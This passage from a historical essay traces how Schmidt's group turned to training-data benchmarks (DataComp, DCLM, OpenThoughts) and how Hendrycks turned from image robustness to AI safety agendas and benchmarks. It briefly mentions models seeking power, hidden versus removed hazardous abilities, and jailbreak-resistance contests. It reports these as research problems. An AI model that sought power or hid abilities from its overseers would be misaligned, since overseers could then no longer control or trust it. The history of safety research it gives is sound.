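The same experiments showed that standard accuracy was a poor guide to which fine-tuned CLIP models would do well under shift. Two models fine-tuned with different learning rates (settings for how fast the weights change) differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points under shift. WiSE-FT largely removed this problem. It also raised shifted accuracy by 3.5 points on satellite images and 6.2 on wildlife photographs compared with ordinary fine-tuning, although zero-shot CLIP scored below 30% on both.

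Six months later the group extended the idea to many models at once. Developers usually fine-tune a model dozens of times with different settings and keep only the best version. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, averaged the versions instead. Their preferred recipe, the greedy soup, ranks the versions by accuracy on held-out images, then adds each in turn to the average unless doing so lowers its accuracy. Of 72 fine-tuned versions of a small CLIP model, the best scored 80.4% on ImageNet and 47.8% under shift, while the greedy soup scored 81.0% and 50.8%.

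A greedy soup made from a much larger Google model reached 90.94% on ImageNet, just above the previous record of 90.88%. Its advantage under distribution shift was also small, at 85.0% against 84.7% for the best single version. Both methods preserve and slightly extend the robustness of a pretrained model, and WiSE-FT requires one that can already do the task zero-shot. A more robust starting model required better pretraining data, and nobody outside OpenAI could inspect the data used to train CLIP.

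### OpenCLIP and LAION-5B

Schmidt's group and LAION, a non-profit organisation that publishes open datasets, set out to build an open reproduction of CLIP. OpenCLIP is their open-source program for training CLIP models. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), with Schmidt among the senior authors, provided the data in *LAION-5B*. They complained that research on image-text models was concentrated in a few industrial laboratories because no public dataset was large enough.

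They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for images with alt-text, the description written for people who cannot see the picture. About 300 small cloud computers downloaded the images. The researchers discarded very short texts and very small files, then used one of OpenAI's CLIP models to measure how well each image matched its text. They dropped the pairs below a fixed similarity, which removed about 90% of some 50 billion images and left 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them with English text. CLIP models trained on 400 million of the pairs matched or came close to the performance of OpenAI's.

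Mehdi Cherti, Schmidt and others then trained OpenCLIP models on up to two billion image-text pairs for *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022). Accuracy improved at a predictable rate as the models and datasets grew, but OpenAI's models improved at a different rate, even though they had identical architectures and similar training methods. Cherti and colleagues attributed the difference to the training data, which agrees with what Fang and colleagues had concluded from much smaller experiments.

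The LAION-5B team left most offensive images in the dataset but tagged them so that users could decide what to exclude, partly to encourage research on dataset curation. Their classifier marked 3% of the dataset's images as sexual or pornographic. They did try to remove illegal images, again using CLIP, but warned that such filters were far from perfect and advised against using the dataset outside academic research. By then, the developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion had already trained it on parts of LAION-5B.

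In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B included links to more than a thousand confirmed images of child sexual abuse and many more suspected ones. LAION withdrew its datasets, and in August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations. Thiel could search LAION-5B because it was public, and nobody could have checked OpenAI's private dataset in the same way. But LAION-5B's makers had published billions of links before anyone made that check, and withdrawing the list could not affect copies already downloaded or models already trained.

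### Why Schmidt turned to data

Schmidt gave a reason for the change of subject while it was happening. In the abstract of a 2023 talk for RIKEN AIP, a Japanese research centre, Schmidt asked whether better algorithms or better data were "the more promising way forward" for making networks reliable under distribution shift. After covering the study of 204 models, weight averaging and the CLIP experiments, Schmidt concluded that CLIP's robustness "actually comes from the pre-training dataset". The abstract ends with LAION-5B and first attempts to improve the robustness models get from pretraining data.

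In the slides *Empirical science of ML*, which cover research from 2019 to 2022, Schmidt pointed out that thousands of papers had proposed new architectures, loss functions and training procedures, while few had tried to improve the training data. The slides end with the open question of how to construct training sets "that yield broadly reliable models".

Schmidt was still giving this explanation three years later. The notes for *CS525*, a graduate course on training data that he taught at Stanford in early 2026, attribute CLIP's robustness to its "improved training data". They add that earlier changes to architectures and training algorithms "failed to achieve meaningful robustness gains" on the same benchmarks. The course begins with ImageNetV2 and the puzzle of CLIP's robustness, then moves on to data for language models, robots and biology. For the final project, students build a training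 set.

The course notes slightly oversimplify the history. Schmidt acknowledges in his slides that data augmentation and adversarial training produced some gains, and Taori and colleagues had measured a substantial gain from augmentation on ImageNet-R. The 2023 abstract is still good evidence of motive because it predates the group's largest dataset projects, so Schmidt did not make up the explanation afterwards to fit them. *LAION-5B* describes a separate reason for building datasets, the wish for public data.

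### DataComp: a contest between datasets

In most machine-learning benchmarks, including ImageNet, everyone trains on the same data and competes with new models and training methods. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) reversed this. Entrants submit a training set, and the organisers' code trains a CLIP model on it with a fixed architecture, settings and amount of computing. The score is the model's average result on 38 zero-shot tasks. Differences in score should therefore come from the data, apart from chance variation between training runs.

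Entrants can bring their own data or choose a subset of CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs from Common Crawl. To build it, Gadre and colleagues tried to download about 40 billion pairs and obtained 16.8 billion. They removed the pairs that their classifiers flagged as unsafe, about 19%. LAION's makers had mostly tagged such material instead of removing it. Gadre and colleagues also blurred faces and removed near-copies of the test images, then randomly sampled the final pool from the remaining 13.1 billion pairs.

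The rules fix the number of training examples, counting repeats, but let entrants choose the size of the dataset. At the largest scale that number is 12.8 billion, which could be the whole pool once or a selection of 3.2 billion pairs four times. A smaller dataset allows stricter selection but means more repetition. Training takes 4 GPU-hours at the smallest of the four scales and about 40,000 at the largest. Filtering methods ranked similarly at different scales, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90, so a university group could learn something useful from the smaller scales.

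The best of the organisers' own entries combined two filters. One kept the 30% of pairs whose image and text matched best, according to an OpenAI CLIP model. The other took pairs with English captions of more than two words, sorted their images into 100,000 groups of similar pictures, and kept the groups closest to ImageNet's training images. The 1.4 billion pairs that passed both filters became DataComp-1B.

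| Selection from CommonPool | Pairs (billions) | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet shifts (%) | Average of 38 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.8 | 72.3 | 61.2 | 62.1 |
| LAION's filter | 1.3 | 75.5 | 63.7 | 63.6 |
| Best image-text matches | 3.8 | 76.4 | 65.5 | 65.0 |
| Both filters (DataComp-1B) | 1.4 | 79.2 | 67.9 | 66.3 |

Training on a ninth of the pool gave better results than training on all of it. This smaller public dataset also beat OpenAI's private one, which had started this line of work. With the same network and the same amount of computing, OpenAI's dataset had given 75.5% on ImageNet and the English part of LAION-5B had given 73.1%.

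The ImageNet figure is a somewhat inflated measure of the recipe's overall benefit, because one of the filters used ImageNet's training images as its template. Adding that filter to the image-text matching raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.8 points but the average over all 38 tasks by only 1.3. Filtering by image-text match alone, which did not use ImageNet, still raised that average by 2.9 points over the unfiltered pool.

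### DCLM: the same contest for language models

A year later the group applied the design to text in *DataComp-LM* (DCLM; Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024). The paper lists Achal Dave, Schmidt and Vaishaal Shankar as joint last authors, a position that usually marks a project's leaders. All three had worked on the study of 204 classifiers and the experiments with CLIP's training data. Shankar had since moved to Apple, so Schmidt was not the only one who changed subject. In 2026 Shankar gave the lecture on DCLM in Schmidt's course.

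DCLM's pool is 240 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from 200 billion web documents. Entrants again change only the data, at five scales, and the benchmark scores the resulting models on 53 tasks. Li and colleagues ran 416 experiments of their own to work out a filtering pipeline:

1. They extracted the text from the original web pages again, because Common Crawl's ready-made text led to worse models.
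2. They applied simple rules from an earlier dataset, RefinedWeb, to remove spam and similar junk.
3. They removed duplicate and nearly duplicate passages.
4. They scored each document with a small classifier and kept the top 10%.

The last step mattered most. Li and colleagues trained the classifier to tell random web pages from good examples, which were answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, a model trained on the filtered pages scored 41.0, compared with 35.7 when Wikipedia supplied the good examples. The simple classifier also beat more elaborate methods, such as asking a language model whether a document was useful. Human judgement was a weak guide. In one experiment, described in Schmidt's course, people agreed on a document's quality 71% of the time, and some filters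 that disagreed with them produced better models.

About 3.8 trillion tokens were left, less than 2% of the pool. A model with 7 billion parameters (weights), trained mainly on these tokens with some code and mathematics added, correctly answered 64% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that Dan Hendrycks and others had introduced. The previous best model with public training data scored 57%, and Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% but used 6.6 times as much computing. As part of the final step, Li and colleagues made a model soup by averaging the weights from two versions of the last stage of training.

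A comparison without those extras better isolates the effect of the data. Li and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 280 billion tokens each, one from their own dataset and one from FineWeb-Edu, another filtered web collection. The first scored 50.8% on MMLU and the second 37.3%. Deleting passages that overlapped with MMLU questions did not lower the score, so leaked questions are unlikely to explain the gap.

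One of their results resembles Nguyen and colleagues' finding that mixing sources can dilute the best one. Adding Wikipedia, books and other supposedly better sources improved models trained on poorly filtered web text but slightly worsened models trained on DCLM's filtered text.

In 2024 Schmidt gave a conference workshop talk, *A data-centric view on reliable generalization*. The notice for the talk describes Schmidt as a member of technical staff at Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, on leave from Washington and about to join Stanford. The title is almost the same as the 2023 talk's, so Schmidt was still presenting data as a route to reliability. In late 2026 Schmidt's Stanford profile, *Ludwig Schmidt*, gave an assistant professorship as the current post and did not list Anthropic.

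### Data for reasoning and for agents

In 2025 the group moved from raw web text to worked solutions. Reasoning models write out a long series of steps before they answer, and a common way to train a small one is to have it imitate a larger "teacher" model's solutions. Companies had released such models without full details of their data. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), with Schmidt and Alexandros Dimakis as joint last authors, reports more than 1,000 experiments on what makes this kind of data good. Each time, the team changed one step in preparing the data, made 31,600 examples, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on them and compared the results.

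Several results contradicted common assumptions. QwQ-32B was the best teacher, although it scored lower than DeepSeek-R1 on several of the tests. Removing solutions that looked wrong did not help. Programming questions from the two best sources gave an average score of 41.3%, compared with 36.4% when the same number of questions came from 16 sources. Asking the teacher for 16 different solutions to one question worked about as well as collecting more questions.

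The final dataset has 1.2 million examples, mostly in mathematics. OpenThinker3-7B, the model trained on it, scored 53% on the 2025 questions of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and 54% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. DeepSeek's model of the same size, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, scored 15 points lower on AIME and 21 points lower on GPQA Diamond.

The next project was about agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer over many steps. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compared 95 sources of tasks for training them. Its joint last authors were Schmidt and Benjamin Feuer, who in 2022 had disputed Fang and colleagues' account of CLIP. Depending on the source of tasks, a trained model completed between 0% and 32% of software repairs. Recordings in which the teacher model took at least five turns made better training data than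 recordings selected in other ways. GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest of the candidate teachers on the benchmarks, but models trained on its recordings did worst.

Again, only some kinds of variety helped. Going from four task sources to 16 lowered the scores on all three development benchmarks. Recording more attempts at the same tasks stopped helping after about 30,000 examples. But when the researchers rewrote 997 questions about a cryptocurrency system into more than 21,000 versions and included these in the training data, larger datasets kept producing better models. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on 100,000 recorded attempts averaged 44.8% on seven agent benchmarks, compared with 40.9% for the best earlier model of that size with public data.

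Several people from the group also worked on one of those benchmarks, Terminal-Bench. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes each of its tasks as an instruction, an isolated computer environment, a reference solution and a set of automatic checks. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, such as compiling code or configuring a system. Ryan Marten and Alex Shaw, who both worked on OpenThoughts-Agent, wrote the announcement of Terminal-Bench 3.0 with Andy Konwinski. Version 3.0 has 74 harder tasks, and the best model at its release, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed about 34% of them. Marten and colleagues made the new version because the leading models' scores on the old one had clustered at around 75% to 84%. Nicholas Carlini, who had worked with Schmidt on the 2020 study of image classifiers, was an adviser.

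### How much of this still measures robustness

The later projects kept the group's way of doing experiments but gradually stopped measuring robustness to distribution shift. DataComp still measured it. Six of its 38 tasks are ImageNet shifts, including ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNetV2, and three more come from WILDS. Gadre and colleagues also found that their models were more robust than the classifiers from the 2020 study. But DataComp ranks entries by the average over all 38 tasks, and across their experiments that average correlated at 0.99 with ImageNet accuracy. Choosing a dataset by this score is therefore nearly the same as choosing it by ImageNet accuracy.

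DCLM's main scores are MMLU accuracy and two averages, over 22 and 53 tasks. All three measure general ability, and none compares a model's accuracy before and after a shift. OpenThoughts and OpenThoughts-Agent set some benchmarks aside until the researchers had finished choosing their data. This guards against tuning to the tests, the worry that led to ImageNetV2. Raoof and colleagues call their five reserved benchmarks "out-of-distribution", using the phrase more loosely to mean tests they did not use during development. There is no baseline for how well a model should do on these tests given its scores elsewhere.

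The published results sometimes allow that comparison anyway. OpenThinker3-7B scored 69.0% on the 2024 AIME questions, which guided its development, and 53.3% on the 2025 questions, which did not. Two competing models scored 71.0% and 68.3% on the 2024 questions, and 50.7% and 47.3% on the 2025 questions. In effective-robustness terms, OpenThinker3-7B did slightly better on the 2025 questions than expected from its 2024 score. But the competition has only 30 questions a year, so the difference amounts to one or two questions.

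The change has a practical reason. Measuring effective robustness requires a standard test set that resembles the training data and a shifted one that does not. Wortsman and colleagues avoided the terms "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" in 2021 because a zero-shot model has not trained on the standard data either. It is even harder to say what a model has not seen when it has trained on trillions of words from the web. Hendrycks and colleagues had the same difficulty in 2020 with the network trained on Instagram pictures.

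Doing well on 53 different tasks is arguably a more important kind of reliability than holding accuracy on sketches of ImageNet objects, but an average can rise while particular abilities get worse. On a set of very hard multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, OpenThinker3-7B scored 10.2%, below the 12.7% of the model it started from. The OpenThoughts agent was ahead of its closest rival on average but 15 points behind it on medical tasks.

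## Dan Hendrycks: from image corruptions to a general safety agenda

Ludwig Schmidt's group moved from classifiers to training data largely because of what CLIP had shown. Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A, moved to language models and then to the risks of AI in general. CLIP could not have caused his first steps, because OpenAI did not publish it until early 2021. Hendrycks and colleagues released ImageNet-R in June 2020, followed in August by ETHICS, which tests how well language models understand morality, and in September by MMLU, the exam that DCLM later used to compare training sets. Much the same people were testing image classifiers and language models that summer, as Steven Basart, Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt co-authored all three benchmarks.

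### From a test of morals to a general exam

ETHICS consists of short scenarios about justice, duty, virtue, wellbeing and everyday moral judgement. In one task, the model judges whether somebody's excuse for refusing a request is reasonable. In a 2024 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*, Hendrycks explained how ETHICS led to MMLU. While he was building the ethics test, language models acquired enough common sense to do fairly well on it, so he looked for harder moral questions and found them in law exams. He then added almost any other exam written for humans.

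Hendrycks and his collaborators spent about a month copying and pasting questions to make an exam in 57 subjects, from history and calculus to professional law. Every question has four possible answers, so guessing gives 25%. The largest version of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released that spring, scored about 44%. Low scores in science and mathematics then led Hendrycks and others to collect MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems.

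By his account, many language researchers disliked MMLU at first. They were studying whether models understood grammar and meaning, and they thought an exam like this would encourage models to memorise the web. Hendrycks thought models already understood English well enough. New tests of linguistic understanding were becoming too easy within a few months, and he wanted to measure what models knew.

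He gave this account four years later, and it may simplify what happened. But it fits the order in which the benchmarks came out. In his account, the main cause was the rapid improvement of language models.

### The agenda of 2021

A year after MMLU, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, proposed a list of safety problems for machine-learning researchers in general. Nicholas Carlini worked at Google, John Schulman at OpenAI and Steinhardt at Berkeley. They sorted the problems into four areas:

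- robustness, or building models that withstand attacks and unusual events
- monitoring, or detecting misuse, unfamiliar inputs and unexpected abilities
- alignment, or giving models objectives that reflect human values and getting them to pursue those objectives
- systemic safety, or using machine learning against dangers in a model's surroundings, such as cyberattacks and rash decisions by governments

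ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R were entirely about distribution shift. In "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", distribution shift became half of the first area, under the heading "Black Swan and Tail Risk Robustness". (A black swan is a rare, extreme event that nobody expected.) Instead of foggy photographs, Hendrycks and colleagues discussed the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading programs wiped out about a trillion dollars of share value within minutes. They also discussed stop signs, which a driverless car has to ignore if they are printed on a shirt or if a traffic officer is holding one upside down.

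They still wanted distribution-shift benchmarks, but harder ones, with larger drops in accuracy and events that people would also struggle with. They also wanted tests of systems that take actions. A digital assistant could use a credit card correctly but book a flight to the wrong city, and no image-labeling test can detect that kind of error.

In 2021, Hendrycks did not think that web-scale data had solved distribution shift. The agenda states that massive datasets are not enough, because cars trained on petabytes of driving data still fail in rare situations on the road. It mentions CLIP in discussing a different problem, which is that developers do not know everything their models can do. As evidence, Hendrycks and colleagues noted that some time after CLIP's release, people using it to generate pictures discovered that adding "generated by Unreal Engine" (software for making video games)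 to a request made the pictures much better. They urged large research groups to search new models for hazardous abilities. In their June 2022 revision, they also asked for ways to make a model forget such an ability, and warned that it might be hard to tell a lost ability from a hidden one.

Hendrycks commented on the timing in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research. He said he had started brainstorming for the document five years earlier, which would be around 2016. He thought it would have been far more confused if he and his co-authors had written it in the autumn of 2020, because it took about a year after GPT-3 "to become reoriented". He wrote this soon after the events, and he named GPT-3, not CLIP, as the turning point. ETHICS and MMLU came out within four months of GPT-3, so he was already testing language models before he had worked out what their progress meant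 for safety research as a whole.

### A change of goal or of means?

Hendrycks says that safety was his aim almost from the start. His first paper, in 2016, introduced the GELU, a mathematical function that is now a standard component of language models. He said on The Cognitive Revolution that he wrote the paper to show he could do ordinary research before he got into safety, and that he had focused on safety "ever since".

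He recalled this eight years later, when he ran a safety organisation, so his account needs support from other evidence, and there is some. In 2021 he already dated his planning for the agenda to 2016. In 2017 he and Kevin Gimpel published a method for detecting inputs unlike a model's training data, and detecting such inputs became a standard problem in the agenda's monitoring area. The abstract of the ImageNet-C paper (2019) mentions safety-critical applications. His explanation for working on images is also plausible: at the time, image tasks were the main way to measure progress in deep learning.

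None of this shows that Hendrycks was thinking about existential risk (the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects) in 2019, and his papers are a poor guide to the question. He wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he and his co-authors had deliberately kept existential risk implicit in the 2021 agenda and avoided the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), because many academics would have stopped reading. He wanted more than a third of machine-learning researchers to work on safety, and expected interesting problems and prestige to attract them better than philosophical arguments would. He could have played down the same motive in 2019, but its absence from his papers that year is not evidence that he had it.

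On balance, Hendrycks seems to have changed his methods more than his aims. He worked on reliability and the detection of unfamiliar inputs from the beginning, and moved that work to whichever models were advancing fastest. His 2019 benchmarks dealt mainly with accidental errors, but by 2021 he was also writing about deliberate misuse and systems that pursue the wrong goals.

### The rule of 2022

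In 2022 Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside wrote openly about existential risk in a series of posts called *Pragmatic AI Safety*. They proposed three principles: use the research methods that already work in machine learning, pay attention to organisations and society as well as to models, and minimise "capabilities externalities".

A capabilities externality is a gain in general ability that safety research causes as a side effect. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) argue that a more intelligent model can avoid more accidents but can also do more damage if someone misuses it or loses control of it. A method that improves a safety measure without changing general ability clearly makes the model safer. If a method improves both, its effect on safety is uncertain, and the safety measure might have risen just as much through ordinary progress. Hendrycks and Mazeika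 therefore ask researchers to report how a safety method affects both safety and general ability, for example by measuring anomaly detection and ImageNet accuracy.

The reasoning resembles effective robustness, which also excludes the part of a gain that standard accuracy predicts. Taori and colleagues used that measure to test whether a technique worked. Hendrycks and Mazeika also wanted to keep safety researchers from speeding up the arrival of powerful AI.

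In the fifth post of the series, Hendrycks and Woodside put two questions to each problem on their list. Some of their answers, shortened, were:

| Problem | Would general progress help? | Would work on it raise general ability? |
|---|---|---|
| Withstanding adversarial attacks on images | Barely | Hardly ever; training against attacks lowers ordinary accuracy |
| Detecting anomalies | Somewhat, without coming close to a solution | Very little, if the model itself stays fixed |
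| Keeping models from seeking power | No, it probably makes things worse | No, it would restrict the model |
| Honesty | Little evidence that it would | Avoidable, though lie detection could bring out hidden knowledge |
| Moral decision-making | Yes | Avoidable, unless researchers model users' preferences about everyday tasks |

The only problem listed under robustness is adversarial attacks, so distribution shift of the ImageNet-R kind is missing. The omission makes sense given the first question, since CLIP had become far more robust to natural shifts without anyone working on robustness. Hendrycks and Mazeika give pretraining as an example of general progress that also improves robustness. They cite a 2019 paper that Hendrycks published with Mazeika and Kimin Lee, so he knew of the effect two years before CLIP.

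But neither text gives this as the reason for leaving distribution shift out, and the rule does not seem to have been strict. Moral decision-making stayed on the list although general progress helps with it. Hendrycks and Woodside also warned that higher standard accuracy does not necessarily bring robustness, and pointed to Tesla, which had petabytes of driving data and still had not solved the problem. They also rated each problem on how neglected it was, and image robustness was clearly not neglected in 2022. The rule fits Hendrycks's departure from distribution shift, but it is at most part of the explanation, because he had begun to leave two years earlier.

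Hendrycks and Mazeika expected some researchers to object that the most serious dangers can only be studied in more capable models, so safety researchers have to help build them. They replied that other people would build those models anyway and that many important problems could be studied without them. This answer is reasonable for someone who studies finished models, but it suits Hendrycks less well because he had helped make MMLU, a test that developers use to improve their models.

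### The Center for AI Safety

Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, in 2022. *X-Risk Analysis*, released in June of that year, still lists Hendrycks at Berkeley and Mantas Mazeika at the University of Illinois. By 2024 both were at the centre, as was Steven Basart. The turn to language models and the 2021 agenda both came before the centre, which gave the existing programme a staff and a public platform.

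In 2021 Hendrycks kept quiet about extinction so as not to put off academics. But in May 2023 the centre published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. By the time of the 2024 interview, Hendrycks was also an adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and had become known for helping to develop and promote SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety.

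### Measuring whether safety tests follow general ability

The answers Hendrycks and Woodside gave in 2022 were mostly judgements. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which was based on an idea of Hendrycks's, replaced some of them with measurements. Safetywashing means presenting a gain in general ability as a gain in safety. The paper uses a three-step method to find out which safety benchmarks make this easy.

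First, they collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including MMLU and MATH, in a table $B$ with one row per model and one column per test. They rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 so that tests with widely spread scores would not dominate.

Next, they reduced each row to a single number with principal component analysis. This technique finds the weighted combination of columns on which the models differ most, called the first principal component, or $\mathrm{PC}_1$. A model's capabilities score is its value on that combination:

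$$\text{capabilities score}_i = (B \cdot \mathrm{PC}_1)_i$$

Models that do well on one of the 12 tests usually do well on the rest, so this one number accounts for 70.8% of the variation in the table. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest models in the group, scored 4.85. Llama-3 8B scored 1.10, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

Finally, they ran the same models on a safety benchmark, arranged the scores so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between safety and capabilities scores. Spearman's method compares only rankings. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of models, then, provided there are no ties,

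$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on general ability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$, or 80%. Reversing the safety scale changes the safety ranks to 4, 5, 3, 1, 2. The squared differences then add up to 36, and $\rho$ becomes −0.8. The correlation has the same strength but the opposite sign.

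The result is the benchmark's capabilities correlation. For comparison, two tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, and Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low. For image models, they skipped the second step and used ImageNet accuracy to measure general ability.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Capabilities correlation (%) |
|---|---|---|
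| ImageNet-A | Labels photographs that fooled a ResNet-50 | 97.9 |
| Gradient attacks on ImageNet | Labels images altered to mislead the model | −41.8 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids doing harm in text adventure games | −49.9 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | Resists prompts designed to get harmful answers | −31.4 |
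| WMDP | Lacks hazardous knowledge | −81.1 to −87.5 |

Two of Hendrycks's own benchmarks, ImageNet-A and ETHICS, are among those whose scores correlate most closely with general ability. Ren and colleagues suggested that ImageNet-A may once have measured something separate from general ability but no longer did. They thought safety researchers should usually leave problems with such a close correlation alone, because more capable models are likely to solve them anyway.

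Taori and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2020 but given nearly the opposite advice. They wanted new algorithms that would make models more accurate under distribution shift than their standard accuracy predicts, whereas Ren and colleagues expected the problem to shrink as standard accuracy rose.

The 97.9% figure, though, comes from 63 adversarially trained image models, not from CLIP and its successors. A correlation of rankings also cannot show that even the best model is good enough. A car could recognise strange stop signs better than every other car and still miss too many of them, which was the worry in the 2021 agenda.

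Gradient attacks, which compute the small change to an image that misleads a model most, gave the opposite result. Among these 63 models, those more accurate on ordinary images tended to resist attacks less well. This supports Hendrycks and Woodside's judgment two years earlier that ordinary progress barely helps against adversaries. The same split appeared in language models, where scores on older adversarial tests mostly correlated with general ability but resistance to jailbreaks did not.

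WMDP is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge that Hendrycks's centre had helped to create. Its correlations with general ability are negative because Ren and colleagues reversed the scale, so that a model with more correct answers about biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyberattacks gets a lower safety score. On the ordinary scale the correlations would be between +81% and +88%, about the same as for TruthfulQA. Models that know more in general also know more that is dangerous, and Ren and colleagues themselves called the negative correlation obvious. The direction still matters for choosing research problems, because more capable models will do better on ImageNet-A without help from safety researchers, but by default they will get lower safety scores on WMDP.

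The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of problem. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Two common measures of calibration are the root-mean-square calibration error and the Brier score. For chat models answering MMLU questions, the first had a correlation of 20.1% with accuracy and the second had one of 95.5%. The Brier score includes a term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, so it measures accuracy as well as calibration. Hendrycks and Woodside had already warned safety researchers about the Brier score in 2022.

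Ren and colleagues found a similar lapse in the history of robustness research. Early work on image corruptions had measures that controlled for general ability, such as ImageNet-C's second score, which subtracts a model's errors on clean images. Later work used them less. This included Hendrycks's own work, since the main result for AugMix was a fall in the plain score, which doesn't subtract those errors.

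*Safetywashing* explains most clearly why a researcher might stop studying natural distribution shift and start studying hazardous knowledge. But it came out in July 2024, four years after ETHICS and MMLU and some months after WMDP, so it cannot have caused those moves. The 2022 rule came early enough to have influenced WMDP. The correlations came later and quantified a preference Hendrycks already had.

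### Why language looked more promising than images

In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, two months after *Safetywashing*, Hendrycks gave another reason for preferring language models. He said robustness in vision had looked "almost hopeless", with researchers gaining perhaps a percentage point or two a year even on a simplified task, while robustness against jailbreaks had improved much faster. His example was circuit breakers, a method that disrupts a language model's internal processing when it starts to produce something harmful. He estimated that it had raised reliability from about 90% to 99%. In a competition then under way, several hundred people had made some 20,000 attempts over about three days to break models protected this way, and none had succeeded, though he said he would not be surprised if someone did the next day.

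The comparison is less direct than it sounds. A robust image classifier has to correctly label a picture that somebody has tampered with, while a language model with circuit breakers only has to avoid giving a harmful answer, even if it produces nonsense instead. Hendrycks himself pointed out that circuit breakers would not help a model tell whether an altered picture shows a dog or a cat. Part of the faster progress therefore comes from an easier goal, although that goal is also the one that matters for preventing misuse. Both comparisons also concern adversaries, not the natural shifts in ImageNet-R.

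Another remark in the interview is more relevant to natural shifts. Hendrycks said that scaling up models is a "rising tide" that often removes weaknesses people had been trying to fix with special engineering. He attributed most of the progress of the previous seven years to computing power and data, and said he would generally bet against research on new architectures. This is close to Schmidt's view of what had made image models robust. Schmidt concluded that researchers should study the data, while Hendrycks concluded that they should look for problems that more data and computing would not solve.

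### From MMLU to paid work

For ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and his colleagues had searched for photographs that people found easy but a classifier got wrong. He kept making tests, but later ones needed questions that were hard for people. By 2024, the best models scored in the high 80s on MMLU, close to the score of about 90% that Hendrycks and his colleagues had estimated for someone at the 95th percentile of test-takers in every subject. Ordinary crowdworkers scored 30% to 40%. Hendrycks expected MMLU to stop being a useful guide to the best models within a year or two.

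He doubted that the high scores came mainly from leaked answers. He argued that a model that had memorised the answers should do about equally well in every subject, but the subjects that had been hard for models two years earlier, such as professional law, were still the hard ones. This is good evidence against wholesale memorisation, though it does not rule out a smaller benefit from having seen some of the questions.

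At the time of the interview, Hendrycks was planning the successor, Humanity's Last Exam, with Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. He had found that he couldn't persuade a small group of specialists to write thousands of questions, so the plan was to ask a very large number of them for one or a few each. Each question had to be too hard for existing models and difficult for experts, and good ones earned prizes from a fund of roughly $500,000 to $1 million. The organisers would keep some questions private to catch developers who trained on the public ones. Hendrycks wanted models to score between 0% and 10% at first, and the leading ones scored below 10% when the exam came out in January 2025.

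Choosing questions that current models fail repeats the method used to build ImageNet-A and has the same weakness. The first scores are low by construction, so they are a poor measure of how far models are from expert knowledge. The scores of later models are more informative.

Hendrycks called it a last exam because he thought a model that passed would have expert knowledge in almost every field, and further question-and-answer tests would be of little use. The exam did not measure whether a model could carry out a long piece of work, so Mazeika and others introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for and counts how often the result is at least as good as the human professional's. At first, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In its November 2026 announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos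 5.2*, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

None of these tests measures robustness to distribution shift. The index measures how much work a system can do. Its freelance projects differ from exam questions, but it has no score on a standard test from which to predict the score under shift.

### Did MMLU help the wrong side?

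The 2022 rule says that safety researchers should avoid speeding up general progress. MMLU seems to break this rule on a large scale. Language model developers competed on it for years, and DCLM chose training data partly by how well the resulting models scored on it. Ren and colleagues write that a benchmark acts as an implicit competition and steers effort and money. They also complain that work by well-known safety researchers tends to count as safety research regardless of its content, and a critic could fairly apply that complaint to MMLU.

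MMLU came out two years before the rule, which excuses it. But Humanity's Last Exam and the Remote Labor Index came out after the rule, and they reward exactly the abilities that safety researchers were not supposed to advance under it.

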